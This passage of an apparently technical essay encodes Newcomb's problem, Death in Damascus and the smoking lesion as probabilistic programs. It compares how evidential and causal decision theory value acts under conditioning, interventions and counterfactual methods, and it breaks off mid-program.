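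The common-cause and choice-first programs are closer still, because the rewriting rules count them as equal. In the common-cause program the choice is just a copy of the disposition, so the programmer may write `choice` in place of `disposition` in the line for the prediction. The result is the choice-first program with an unnecessary first line. But the two programs represent different accounts of how the predictor works, and intervening on the choice can give different results in each.

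It is even possible to remove the predictor:

```
choice ← uniform{both, one}
payoff ← case choice of
           both ↦ 4/5 $1 + 1/5 $11
           one  ↦ 1/5 $0 + 4/5 $10
return (choice, payoff)
```

EDT still values the acts at $3 and $8. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* points out that, in general, merging all of a model's hidden states into one leaves evidential values unchanged but can change causal ones. The modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and the paper describes finding a general principle for this as an open question.

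### What the uniform draws contribute

The four programs agree because each starts from uniform draws. Suppose instead that the predictor forecasts `one` 98 times in 100, and leave the other lines of the prediction-first program alone. For an agent that takes only B2, the probability that B2 is full is now

(0.98 × 0.8) / (0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2) ≈ 0.995,

and for an agent that takes both boxes it is

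(0.98 × 0.2) / (0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 0.925.

The expected payoffs are about $9.95 for taking only B2 and $10.25 for taking both boxes, so EDT now recommends taking both. The post-selection program gives the same figures if its prediction line changes in the same way. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing in either program only if the probability of forecasting `one` lies between about 3 and 97 per cent.

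This result doesn't apply to the original problem, because when the forecast is `one` 98 times in 100, the predictor correctly predicts fewer than 8 per cent of the agents that take both boxes, which contradicts the story. The choice-first and common-cause programs are more robust because they set the accuracy for each choice directly. The $8 and $3 therefore stay the same for any starting probabilities that give both acts a chance.

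The post-selection program also depends on how the programmer treats uncertain evidence. Di Lavore and colleagues compare two rules, named after Judea Pearl and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Pearl's rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by a factor, then normalises. The `keep` variable does this, with factors of 4/5 for a match and 1/5 for a mismatch. Jeffrey's rule treats the evidence as a new distribution, so a match must end up with probability 4/5 whatever its prior probability.

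The two rules agree on the program above because two independent fair draws match half the time. They would disagree if the prediction and the choice were each `one` with probability 0.9. The draws would then match 82 per cent of the time by chance. Pearl's rule would raise this to about 95 per cent, while Jeffrey's would lower it to 80 per cent. Jeffrey's rule would still get only the overall accuracy right, since the predictor would correctly predict just 9 per cent of the agents that take both boxes. Neither rule guarantees the accuracy specified in the story for each choice.

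### A general scheme for evidential decisions

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* sets out a scheme for evidential decision problems in general, with three parts:

- The environment draws the circumstances of the problem and shows some of them to the agent.
- The agent chooses an act, which may depend on what it has been shown.
- A final step takes the circumstances and the act, removes combinations that conflict with the problem's description, and computes the utility.

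The first part of the final step is a compatibility constraint, which in Newcomb's problem requires the prediction to match the choice. To evaluate an act, the programmer observes that the agent has chosen it, normalises the resulting subdistribution over utilities and takes the average. EDT recommends the act with the highest average.

The paper's Haskell program for Newcomb's problem follows this scheme for a perfect predictor. A function takes an act `x`, draws the agent's act `a` and the prediction `p` uniformly, observes that `a` equals both `p` and `x`, and returns the outcome. Another function, `argmax`, tries each `x` and returns the one with the highest normalised average, which is `OneBox`.

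If the agent sees nothing before choosing, the line that draws its choice multiplies every remaining probability by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. This line matters more when the agent sees something first, as in the transparent-box version of the problem.

Post-selection suits this scheme well. The agent's act may depend only on what the agent has been shown, which in Newcomb's problem is nothing, so the act's correlation with the prediction must come from elsewhere, and the constraint supplies it. The scheme does not allow the prediction-first program, in which the choice depends on a prediction that the agent cannot see.

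The same paper uses a common cause for another problem, Death in Damascus. Death predicts whether a merchant will be in Damascus or Aleppo and goes to the predicted city to meet him. In the version with a coin, the program first draws a type of merchant, who either flees to Aleppo, stays in Damascus or tosses a coin to decide. Death knows the type but cannot predict the coin. The merchant's strategy and Death's destination both depend on the type, and the program conditions on the strategy. EDT recommends tossing the coin, which lets the merchant escape half the time.

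### Which programs are faithful to the story

An encoding of Newcomb's problem has to produce the right table. A stricter test is whether each line of the program also corresponds to something in the story, and the four programs differ on this test.

The post-selection program does not model how the predictor works. It draws the prediction independently of the agent and then discards half of all runs, a step that corresponds to nothing in the story. In the Monty Hall program, the observe statement records something the player sees, the open left door. The agent in Newcomb's problem chooses without seeing whether the prediction is correct, so the observe statement instead represents background knowledge about the predictor's accuracy.

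Read literally, the program fits a different story better. A "predictor" on a game show makes each forecast by tossing a coin. The producer broadcasts four in five of the games where the forecast is right and one in five of the others. Among the broadcast games, the predictor is right four times in five, whichever choice the player makes. A player who knew that their game would be broadcast would calculate evidential expected values of $8 and $3 for the two choices, even though the predictor has no skill.

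The choice-first program has a mechanism, but it computes the forecast from a choice that the agent has not yet made. MacDermott and colleagues say that the arrow from decision to prediction in their graph is not causal. Wolpert and Benford do not object to the order, because their analysis contains no time variable. It applies equally if the prediction comes after the choice, or even if the algorithm watches the agent choose. But if the algorithm watches the agent and then fills the box, taking only B2 helps to put the $10 there, and the argument that the contents are already fixed no longer applies. An analysis that treats the two cases alike therefore omits a difference that two-boxers consider essential.

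The prediction-first program correctly puts the prediction before the choice, but its second line makes the choice depend on a prediction the agent doesn't know. MacDermott and colleagues note that an arrow from the prediction to the choice would not be causal, because changing the prediction would not change the choice. The line makes sense as a description of what the agent should believe about its own choice given the contents of the box, but not of how it chooses.

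In the common-cause program, every dependence can be causal because the agent's disposition leads to its choice and the predictor reads that disposition beforehand. MacDermott and colleagues add the predisposition to their graph for this reason. The program then needs a variable that isn't in the story and an assumption about whether the errors come from the predictor or the agent. Still, a skilled predictor must base its forecasts on something, and some earlier fact about the agent is the obvious candidate.

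A defender of post-selection can reply that the story specifies only a correlation. It does not specify whether the predictor scans brains, studies past behaviour or questions the agent's friends, so a program that includes a mechanism adds to the story. This defence is sufficient for EDT, because no mechanism that preserves the table could change the $8 or the $3. It is weaker as a claim about the whole story, in which the predictor also acts first and nothing the agent does can alter the contents of the boxes. The joint distribution records neither fact, so working out what would happen if the agent chose differently requires a program that records both.

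## Adding interventions and computing the causal answer

Causal decision theory needs an intervention, do(choice = v), because observing `choice = both` changes the probabilities of everything correlated with the choice, including the forecast. The intervention puts `choice ← v` in place of the statement that sets `choice` and leaves the other statements unchanged. The program assigns each variable only once, so only one statement needs replacing. Sjölander does the same with structural equations, deleting the variable's equation and substituting the fixed value wherever the variable appears in the other equations.

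To value an act, CDT makes this replacement, runs the edited program and averages the payoffs.

### Replacing the line for the choice

After do(choice = both), the common-cause program reads as follows, with the payoff lines unchanged:

```
disposition ← uniform{both, one}
choice ← both
prediction ← case disposition of
               both ↦ 4/5 both + 1/5 one
               one  ↦ 1/5 both + 4/5 one
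```

The choice no longer depends on the disposition, so it carries no information about the forecast. The prediction is `both` with probability 1/2 × 4/5 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/2, and the expected payoff is

1/2 × $1 + 1/2 × $11 = $6.

With `choice ← one` in the second line, it is 1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × $10 = $5. CDT therefore takes both boxes.

In the prediction-first program, the intervention deletes the line that made the choice depend on the prediction. The prediction is still a fair draw, so the values are again $6 and $5.

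The fair draws affect the dollar amounts but not CDT's recommendation. If the forecast is `one` with probability q, taking both boxes is worth $1 + $10q and taking only B2 is worth $10q. Taking both is worth $1 more for every q, so CDT recommends it in these programs however accurate the predictor is.

In the choice-first program, the intervention replaces the first line, but the next line still computes the forecast from the choice. Setting the choice to `both` makes the forecast `both` with probability 4/5, for an expected payoff of $3. Setting the choice to `one` gives an expected payoff of $8, so the same rule now takes only B2.

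A causal decision theorist would blame the program for this. The rule assumes that each line computes an effect from its causes, but the choice-first program computes the forecast from a choice the agent makes later. Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem has no arrow between the act and the prediction. They are related through earlier facts, such as the agent's education and the decision theory it follows, so the model is similar to the common-cause program but more detailed.

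The prediction-first program gives the same values as the common-cause program only because the intervention removes its non-causal line. An intervention on the forecast would expose the fault. Suppose somebody secretly changes the forecast to `one`. The prediction-first program would then give the agent an 80 per cent chance of taking only B2, whereas the common-cause program would keep the chance at 50 per cent, which is correct when the agent cannot know about the change.

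### Two answers from the post-selection program

Read literally, the definition of do leaves the post-selection program's observe statement in place:

```
prediction ← uniform{both, one}
choice ← both
keep ← case (prediction, choice) of
         (both, both) ↦ 4/5 true + 1/5 false
         (one, both)  ↦ 1/5 true + 4/5 false
observe keep = true
```

The run with the forecast `both` is left with weight 1/2 × 4/5 = 2/5, and the run with the forecast `one` is left with weight 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. Normalising these weights gives 4/5 and 1/5, so taking both boxes is worth $3. The same steps give $8 for taking only B2.

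The programmer could instead use the observation once, to update the original random draws, and set the choice afterwards:

```
prediction ← uniform{both, one}
choice ← uniform{both, one}
keep ← case (prediction, choice) of
         (both, both) ↦ 4/5 true + 1/5 false
         (one, one)   ↦ 4/5 true + 1/5 false
         (both, one)  ↦ 1/5 true + 4/5 false
         (one, both)  ↦ 1/5 true + 4/5 false
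observe keep = true
new_choice ← both
```

The payoff now depends on `prediction` and `new_choice`. After the observe statement, each prediction has weight 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4, or probability 1/2 after normalisation. The expected payoff is $6 for taking both boxes and $5 for taking only B2.

| Program | Value of both boxes | Value of only B2 | CDT takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-cause | $6 | $5 | both |
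| Prediction-first | $6 | $5 | both |
| Choice-first | $3 | $8 | only B2 |
| Post-selection, observing after the intervention | $3 | $8 | only B2 |
| Post-selection, observing before the intervention | $6 | $5 | both |

The contrast is sharper with the perfect predictor of Di Lavore and colleagues. Imposing `observe prediction = choice` after the intervention gives $1 for taking both boxes and $10 for taking one, while imposing it before the intervention gives $6 for both and $5 for one.

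The game show helps explain the two results. Its "predictor" tosses a coin, and its producer mostly broadcasts games in which the forecast was correct. Suppose an experimenter assigns choices to players at random. Among the broadcast games, two-boxers average $3 and one-boxers $8. Among all games, two-boxers average $6 and one-boxers $5. The broadcast games are a poor guide to what a choice causes, because the choice affects whether the game is broadcast but not how much money is already in the box.

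This favours observing first, at least for someone who wants to know the effects of an act. A one-boxer can reply that the observe statement represents the predictor's known accuracy, which should hold for any choice the agent makes, including the new one. So the order of the two operations is part of the philosophical argument, and the programmer can't settle it beforehand as a technical detail.

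The post-selection program also violates the causal Markov condition, which Stern (2016) relies on in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, and the usual rules for interventions were not made for such a case. The condition entails that if two variables are correlated, one causes the other or they share a common cause. Programs with only sampling statements satisfy it if their lines follow the causal order. In the post-selection program, the prediction and the choice end up correlated although neither affects the other and nothing affects both.

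### Equal programs with different causal answers

All four programs denote the same joint distribution over predictions and choices, but their causal answers differ. The distribution alone therefore does not determine the effect of an intervention. An intervention acts on the program's text, or on the causal structure that the text represents.

Programs can give different answers under intervention even when the rewriting rules count them as equal. Those rules turn the common-cause program into the choice-first program with an unused first line, which gives $3 and $8 under intervention instead of $6 and $5. A compiler that rewrote the code this way before intervening would change CDT's recommendation. The program with no predictor, which draws the payoff directly from the choice, also gives $3 and $8.

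One remedy is to delete the line for the choice and make the choice an input to the program. The common-cause program then denotes a map from choices to payoffs with averages of $6 and $5, and the choice-first program denotes one with averages of $3 and $8. These maps are different mathematical objects, so rewriting cannot turn one program into the other. But the programmer has to delete the line before simplifying anything.

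We can't tell which program is right from a record of past players, but we could from an experiment. The experimenter would let the predictor fill B2 or leave it empty, then toss a coin to decide each player's choice. If the common-cause program is correct, B2 will be full half the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. If the choice-first program is correct, it will be full for 80 per cent of the one-boxers and 20 per cent of the two-boxers, even though the coin was tossed after the predictor had finished.

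The result also depends on which variable the programmer treats as the agent's choice. In the common-cause program, do(disposition = both) gives $3 and do(disposition = one) gives $8, because the predictor reads the disposition. Theories that evaluate policies do something closer to intervening on the disposition.

### Update, intervene, rerun

Pearl's standard procedure for answering a question that combines evidence with an intervention has three steps. Abduction uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the hidden random draws, action applies the intervention, and prediction reruns the program with draws from the updated probabilities. The second treatment of the post-selection program follows these steps.

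In *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023) illustrate the procedure with a road beside a field. It is spring or summer with probability 0.5. In those seasons a sprinkler is on with probability 0.7 and it rains with probability 0.1. In autumn and winter the sprinkler is off and it rains with probability 0.6. The road is slippery if it rains or the sprinkler is on. Someone sees that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery, and asks for the probability that the road would be slippery if the sprinkler were off.

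The sprinkler runs only in spring and summer, so it must be one of those seasons. With the sprinkler off, only rain could make the road slippery, and the answer is 0.1. Intervening first would make the conditional probability undefined, because no run with the sprinkler switched off satisfies the observation that it is on.

Kiesel and colleagues work in ProbLog, a language of logical rules and facts that hold with stated probabilities. To intervene on a proposition, they erase every rule that could establish it, then add it as a fact if the intervention makes it true. For counterfactuals, they make two copies of the rules, which share their random facts. They apply the evidence to the first copy and the intervention to the second. In the example, the first copy establishes the season, and the second uses that season with the sprinkler off. They adapted this method from the twin networks that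 Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994, and proved that it agrees with Pearl's procedure. The post-selection program with `new_choice` is a small version of the twin-copy method that duplicates only the lines the new choice can affect.

Copying a large program takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, Habib, Belle and He (2026) rewrite a single copy instead. They delete the rules for the variable they intervene on and, in other rules that use it, replace it with a new variable that has the fixed value. In their experiments, this cut running time by about 35 per cent compared with twin networks. They also object that twin networks link the actual and hypothetical worlds through assumptions that no experiment could test.

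Their paper is less clear about the order of operations. Its algorithm for answering a query conditions on the evidence inside the rewritten program, after the intervention, but the proof in its appendix conditions on the evidence in an unaltered copy. The two methods agree if the intervention cannot affect the evidence, but otherwise they can give different answers.

Suppose someone sees only that the road is slippery and asks whether it would still be slippery with the sprinkler off. Before any intervention, the probability of rain is 0.35 and the probability of a slippery road is 0.665, so the counterfactual answer is the probability that it rained, 0.35/0.665, or about 53 per cent. Conditioning after the intervention gives 100 per cent, because it removes every run in which the road is not slippery. For the post-selection program, the printed algorithm would give $3 and $8, and the version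 in the proof would give $6 and $5.

Even a program with the right causal arrows may not settle a counterfactual question. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?*, describe a patient who receives a treatment with probability 0.5, and recovers with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.5 if not. They write two programs for this:

- One program gives everyone a 0.5 chance of recovering for a reason unrelated to treatment, and gives treated patients a further 0.4 chance of being cured by it.
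- The other draws recovery separately for each case, with probability 0.7 for treated patients and 0.5 for untreated ones.

Both programs produce the same distribution, and in both the treatment affects recovery. Suppose an untreated patient recovered, and we want the probability that they would also have recovered with treatment. In the first program, it is 1, because the reason for their recovery would still have been there. In the second, it is 0.7, because treatment would have meant a different draw.

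The choice-first program for Newcomb's problem has the same gap. Suppose an agent takes only B2 and finds $10. If a single draw makes the predictor right or wrong whatever the agent does, the agent would have received $1 by taking both boxes. If the program makes a separate draw for each choice, the expected payoff from taking both would have been $3. The notation `4/5 both + 1/5 one` does not distinguish these cases. The difference doesn't affect CDT's answer, because before the agent acts, the value of do(choice = both) is $3 either way.

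*Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) treats a probabilistic program as a deterministic one that reads random bits from a tape. If the tape stays fixed while the program changes, every question about what would have happened has a definite answer. The programmer still has to decide which line reads which bits.

### Interventions in other languages

Several probabilistic languages provide interventions, so programmers don't have to edit each program by hand. *MultiVerse* (2019) reports that Pyro, a probabilistic language based on Python, has a built-in intervention mechanism, and that users can implement one in Edward, a similar language. Counterfactual questions took more work in both languages, because users had to modify the model or create several versions of it. The MultiVerse system handles these questions by importance sampling, which draws possible values for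 the hidden variables and weights them by how well they fit the evidence.

OmegaC is a language designed for such questions. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021) describes it as the earlier language Omega extended with a version of Pearl's do operator, and explains counterfactual queries as combining conditioning and intervention.

Witty, Jensen and colleagues (2019) take the idea of editing the text furthest in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, where they represent an intervention as a program that edits another program's source code. It can fix a variable, shift its value, change its variance or alter which variables depend on which. Their prototype, written in the language Gen, also treats the original source code as uncertain and uses data from observations and interventions to infer which causal program is likely to be correct.

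That kind of inference would help with Newcomb's problem only if somebody had run the experiment with the coin. Otherwise, a built-in do operator will run on the choice-first program just as it does on the common-cause program, because it cannot check whether a program's lines represent causes.

### Ruling out failure instead of intervening

In *Monoidal Context Theory*, Román (2023) derives the causal answer without a do operator and divides Newcomb's problem among three parties that exchange messages. The predictor sends a forecast, and the agent sends a choice. A "stage" receives both, computes the payoff and passes the choice on to the predictor. The predictor therefore has two parts, one that makes the forecast and one that later learns the agent's choice.

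On the evidential reading, the second part compares the choice with the forecast and fails if they differ. This has the same effect as an observe statement. With a perfect predictor and prizes of €1 and €1,000, only combinations where the choice matches the forecast remain, so the agent should take one box.

On the causal reading, every process must be total, meaning that its probabilities always sum to 1 and it can never fail. The second part of the predictor receives a choice and produces no output, so it could only succeed or fail. Because it can't fail, it has no effect. The forecast then gives no information about the choice, and the agent should take both boxes.

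This reading gives $6 and $5 with the sums in the running example and a fair draw for the forecast. It directly rules out post-selection. The order of the messages rules out the choice-first program, which is total but needs the choice before it can make a forecast. Román's agent is also a separate component, so the modeller can swap in an agent that always takes both boxes instead of intervening.

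The drawback of this approach is that Román's agent and predictor share no earlier state, so once failure is impossible, the forecast and the choice are independent and the predictor has no skill. Neal made the same criticism of the two-boxer's game in Wolpert and Benford's analysis. The common-cause program is better in this respect because its predictor is right 4 times in 5 until the intervention cuts the link.

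Totality is also too strict as a general account of causal decision theory. In the Monty Hall problem, a causal decision theorist should learn from seeing the host open a door, but the observe statement that represents this learning removes runs. The restriction would have to apply only to observations that the agent's act can affect, and to enforce that, the programmer would again need to know what the act affects.

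Román doesn't claim to resolve Newcomb's problem. In the formal treatment, the dispute becomes whether the agent may infer anything about the predictor from its own action when no causal path leads from the action to the predictor.

### Whether a decision is an intervention

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that evidential and causal decision theorists could use the same formula, expected utility conditional on the act. On their account, the two sides agree on how to choose rationally but disagree on whether deciding is an intervention. Judea Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock have since endorsed this use of causal models.

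For Meek and Glymour, an intervention is an event in the model. It is an outside cause that fixes the act and is independent of the act's other causes. A program can represent it as an extra variable:

```
disposition ← uniform{both, one}
override ← 9/10 off + 1/20 both + 1/20 one
choice ← case override of
           off  ↦ disposition
           both ↦ both
           one  ↦ one
prediction ← case disposition of
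               both ↦ 5/6 both + 1/6 one
               one  ↦ 1/6 both + 5/6 one
```

Something overrides the agent's disposition one time in ten. The predictor reads the disposition correctly 5 times in 6, so it predicts the choice correctly 4 times in 5. The expected payoff is $3 after observing `choice = both` and $8 after observing `choice = one`. It is $6 after observing `override = both` and $5 after observing `override = one`. Ordinary conditioning can produce either theory's answer, depending on which variable the agent thinks it is setting.

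The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises several objections to this proposal in a blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. One is that there may be no override. For example, nothing in the common-cause program could break the link between disposition and choice, yet the agent still has a decision to make. A robot whose code determines its behaviour faces the same problem, and many people study decision theory because they want to program such agents.

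Stern accepts that some agents can't intervene, and argues that they should follow EDT. With a perfect predictor and the usual prizes, an agent is certain to get $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. The same reasoning applies to a predictor that is right 95 per cent of the time, if its errors are pure chance and have no hidden cause that an agent could exploit. The expected payoff is then $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. Stern answers the objection that such an agent has nothing left to decide by saying that the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, and that it settles this by deciding.

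A causal decision theorist could also return to replacing the line from outside, which requires no override in the program. The edited program may then describe something that could never happen to this agent, and the theorist has to explain why it should guide the agent's choice.

Some overrides may be outside the agent's control. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles that sometimes make people take one box. These are interventions in the technical sense, since they are independent of the agent's disposition. But the agent can't produce them at will, so it seems wrong to judge one-boxing by what happens when they occur. In a similar case from Stern, a predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. Stern argues that an agent in that situation should be certain that it is not intervening, and should follow EDT.

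Stern considers a hybrid rule for an agent that is unsure whether its decision is an intervention. The rule averages the two theories' values, weighted by the agent's credence C that the decision is an intervention. In the running example, taking both boxes is worth $6C + $3(1 − C) and taking only B2 is worth $5C + $8(1 − C), so the rule recommends both boxes only if C is above 5/6. With the traditional prizes and a 95 per cent predictor, the threshold is 899/900.

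Stern rejects this rule because an agent may intervene with respect to one cause and not another. For example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, while an obsession with Halloween makes children more likely to have yellowish skin and to be ostracised at school. Moriah's decision to colour her skin has nothing to do with her iron levels, so it should not make her expect fatigue. But the decision may well come from an obsession with Halloween, in which case it is a sign that she will be ostracised. A single probability that she is intervening cannot represent this difference, but a program can if the programmer gives her intention its own line and makes it depend on the obsession and not on the iron deficiency.

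Schwarz's remaining objection, which develops a point of Stern's, concerns agents who are unsure which causal model is correct. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. Under one, an intervention and a good outcome each have probability 0.9. Under the other, each has probability 0.1. The two events are independent under both hypotheses, so intervening does nothing to bring about the outcome. But learning that an intervention has occurred makes the first hypothesis 90 per cent likely, and raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.5 to

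0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

An agent that conditions on its own intervention acts on a spurious correlation, which is a reason not to observe a variable such as `override`. Replacing the line that sets the variable would leave the hypotheses equally likely and the probability at 0.5.

Stern's solution is to evaluate each act separately under every causal hypothesis K, then average the results using the agent's credences from before the act:

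EU(act) = Σ P(K) · E[U | do(act), K].

In the example this gives 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.5, as it should. The formula also covers an agent that is unsure which Newcomb program describes its situation. If the agent has credence r in the choice-first program and 1 − r in the common-cause program, taking both boxes is worth $6 − $3r and taking only B2 is worth $5 + $3r, so it should take only B2 if r exceeds 1/6.

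Schwarz argues that this formula makes interventions unnecessary. B2 is already either full or empty when the agent chooses, and each possibility can count as a causal hypothesis. Averaging each act's payoffs over the two cases, weighted equally, gives $6 and $5, and the calculation uses only ordinary conditioning. Schwarz notes that this is more or less the causal decision theory that the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed in the early 1980s.

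Schwarz's method gives $6 and $5 on all four programs, including the choice-first program, because it needs only the joint distribution and the payoffs. But the programmer has to declare that the agent cannot influence the forecast, and use the forecast to define the hypotheses. Someone who believed that the predictor responded to the choice would refuse to do so. The method also needs a variable for the forecast or the contents of B2, so it does not work on the program that draws the payoff directly from the choice.

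## Giving the agent's own choice a probability

All the Newcomb programs above draw the agent's choice at random, either directly or through a disposition, and then compute what the agent should choose. This seems odd, because the agent is about to make that choice itself. The probabilities used in the draw can mean different things, and in some problems the recommended choice depends on their values.

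### What the draw can stand for

The prior over the agent's acts may be only a placeholder that gives each act the positive probability EDT needs, like the "uninformative prior" in the Newcomb program of *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*.

The draw may also represent a frequency. The same paper's program for Death in Damascus samples a merchant from "the population of the world".

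The probability of an act may instead represent the agent's credence that it will choose that act once it has finished deliberating, as in Huttegger's (2023) *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Neal connects this credence to the frequency of the choice. Someone who sees themselves as typical should expect to take one box with a probability equal to the share of people who do.

Some philosophers think deliberating agents should not have such credences. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi argues that unconditional probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deliberation, though they need not be incoherent. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek gives the example of someone who will choose between red and white wine at dinner. The diner may already have a probability for each, and Hájek denies that keeping them becomes irrational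 once deliberation begins.

The standard theory in economics, which goes back to Leonard Savage, assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to acts. A programmer can follow it by making the choice an input, as in the previous section. But the common-cause program would still need a line for the disposition that the predictor reads, so an agent that doesn't predict its own choice still has to estimate that disposition.

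A variant of Newcomb's problem that Neal calls impersonal shows how much a frequency can matter. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on whether most people take one box. The agent knows only that the share of one-boxers is either 4/5 or 1/5.

```
share ← uniform{4/5, 1/5}
choice ← case share of
           4/5 ↦ 4/5 one + 1/5 both
           1/5 ↦ 1/5 one + 4/5 both
prediction ← case share of
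               4/5 ↦ one
               1/5 ↦ both
```

This program gives the same joint distribution as the four earlier ones, so an agent following EDT again compares $8 with $3 and takes only B2. Intervening on the choice gives $6 for taking both boxes and $5 for taking one, and Neal argues for taking both. The agent's choice is evidence about the forecast only because it is evidence about what other people do. If the agent learned the share, or thought its own choice was no evidence about anyone else's, it would take both boxes under EDT too.

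Neal also explains that a predictor could set this up by telling a sample of people a candidate pair of shares, watching what they choose, and adjusting the pair until one of the two figures is true.

### The smoking lesion

To encode the smoking lesion problem, suppose half the population has a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Four in five people with the gene smoke, compared with one in five people without it, and cancer occurs exactly when the gene is present.

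```
gene ← uniform{present, absent}
smoke ← case gene of
          present ↦ 4/5 yes + 1/5 no
          absent  ↦ 1/5 yes + 4/5 no
cancer ← gene
```

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* gives smoking a utility of +1 and cancer a utility of −1,000. Observing `smoke = yes` raises the probability of the gene to 4/5, and observing `smoke = no` lowers it to 1/5. EDT therefore compares

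1 − 0.8 × 1,000 = −799 for smoking with −0.2 × 1,000 = −200 for abstaining,

and abstains. An intervention on `smoke` leaves the probability of the gene at 1/2. CDT compares −499 with −500, and smokes.

CDT prefers smoking by exactly 1 however common the gene is. EDT smokes only if smokers are less than 0.1 percentage points more likely than abstainers to have the gene, since with a larger gap the expected harm exceeds the pleasure. The programmer can't treat the probability of smoking as a placeholder here, because it follows from the gene's frequency and the smoking rates, which are facts in the story.

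Unlike Newcomb's problem, this one has an answer that nearly everyone accepts. Neal knows of nobody who denies that an agent with these beliefs should smoke. EDT's defenders have therefore mostly tried to show that their theory, properly applied, also recommends smoking.

### Noticing the desire

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that the gene can affect a rational person's choice only through their beliefs and desires. Suppose it produces a craving, and smoking depends only on the craving:

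```
gene ← uniform{present, absent}
desire ← case gene of
           present ↦ 4/5 yes + 1/5 no
           absent  ↦ 1/5 yes + 4/5 no
smoke ← case desire of
          yes ↦ 9/10 yes + 1/10 no
          no  ↦ 1/10 yes + 9/10 no
cancer ← gene
observe desire = yes
```

An agent that notices its craving already has evidence that it carries the gene. The probability of the gene is then 4/5 whether or not the agent smokes, so EDT compares −799 for smoking with −800 for abstaining, and smokes. This is the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is whatever the agent notices. The program needs the one-in-ten lapses so that some runs contain an agent that has the craving and abstains.

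Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument. Let T describe the agent's beliefs and desires, and let C be the common cause. If C affects the act only through T, then

P(act | T, C) = P(act | T, not C).

Independence is symmetric, so once the agent knows T, its act gives no further information about C or any state that depends on the act only through C. Eells called T a metatickle and thought that a sophisticated agent always has access to one. He concluded that an EDT agent should also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

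Vassend (2022) explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that, in causal terms, the defence amounts to conditioning on a confounder, a variable that creates a correlation between act and outcome without the act causing the outcome. Statisticians do the same when they compare smokers and non-smokers who share a gene. Conditioning on the craving works as well as conditioning on the gene because the craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking.

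One objection is that the tickle defence changes the problem. Arif Ahmed, himself a defender of EDT, remarks that an agent that can sense its tickle is not in a real smoking lesion case. The program for the defence has an extra observe statement, which supports his point. Neal also doubts that the tickle explains why people think the agent should smoke. They may be reasoning causally, and the tickle may have been added afterwards to keep causes out of the argument.

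The defence also works only if the agent introspects very accurately. Suppose the agent doesn't observe `desire` itself, only a feeling that matches it 99 per cent of the time. After noticing the feeling, the agent still learns something from its own act, because abstaining is evidence that the feeling was a false alarm. The probability of the gene is about 0.799 if the agent smokes and 0.75 if it abstains. The expected utility is then about −798 for smoking and −750 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining. With these utilities, EDT recommends smoking only if the feeling is right more than 99.98 per cent of the time.

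In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and the agent has to choose without knowing its own preferences. An agent that follows functional decision theory smokes anyway, because changing the output of its decision function does not change the probability of the lesion.

A deeper objection is that the gene might affect which decision rule people use. Eells and Ahmed both dismissed this. Eells argued that a rational person's beliefs and desires settle which act is correct, so the gene has no rule left to influence. Ahmed argued that a gene for smoking would also affect people who have never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT agree for these people, so the gene can't work by influencing which theory people follow.

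Neal answers Ahmed with a story in which everyone knows all the facts and wants to smoke. If smokers still get more cancer, even though smoking doesn't cause it, the gene probably inclines people towards a decision rule such as CDT. Against Eells, Neal points out that whichever side is right, careful people have made mistakes about decision theory for decades.

In this story the agent has no informative craving to notice, so EDT abstains again. The agent might notice which rule it follows, but if the rule determines the act, every run with the other act has probability zero and EDT cannot compare the two acts. Neal thinks the agent should still smoke. If you noticed that people who make good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, you would hardly expect to avoid cancer by deciding badly on purpose. Neal admits that this appeals to intuition, and an evidentialist could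 accept abstaining here as an unwelcome consequence of the theory.

Vassend's complaint is different and directly concerns the probability of the act. A computer works most of the time, and its owner doesn't know how to repair it. The obvious reasoning is that leaving it alone will change nothing and tampering will make it worse. EDT can't express both of these claims. Say the computer will work tomorrow with probability 0.95 if left alone and 0.5 if the owner tampers with it, and the owner gives tampering a probability of 0.5. The overall probability that it will work is then the average, 0.725, so leaving it alone appears to improve its chances. CDT can treat doing nothing as making no intervention. EDT still recommends the right act in this example, so the complaint is about its reasons. The complaint has more force when the owner has no precise probabilities and must rely on the reasoning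 alone.

### Adding the agent's theory to the program

Sjölander identifies another fault in the smoking lesion program. An agent that follows EDT or CDT does whatever its theory and its model of the situation recommend. If everybody follows one of these theories with the same correct model, people make the same choice whether or not they have the gene. The gene then has no effect on smoking, which contradicts the program line that makes it a cause. For the gene to affect smoking directly, some people must follow neither theory.

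Sjölander's repair is to add a variable for the decision theory each agent follows and another for its subjective model, meaning its beliefs about the situation. Suppose one person in ten follows EDT, one in ten follows CDT, and all of them have correct models:

```
gene ← uniform{present, absent}
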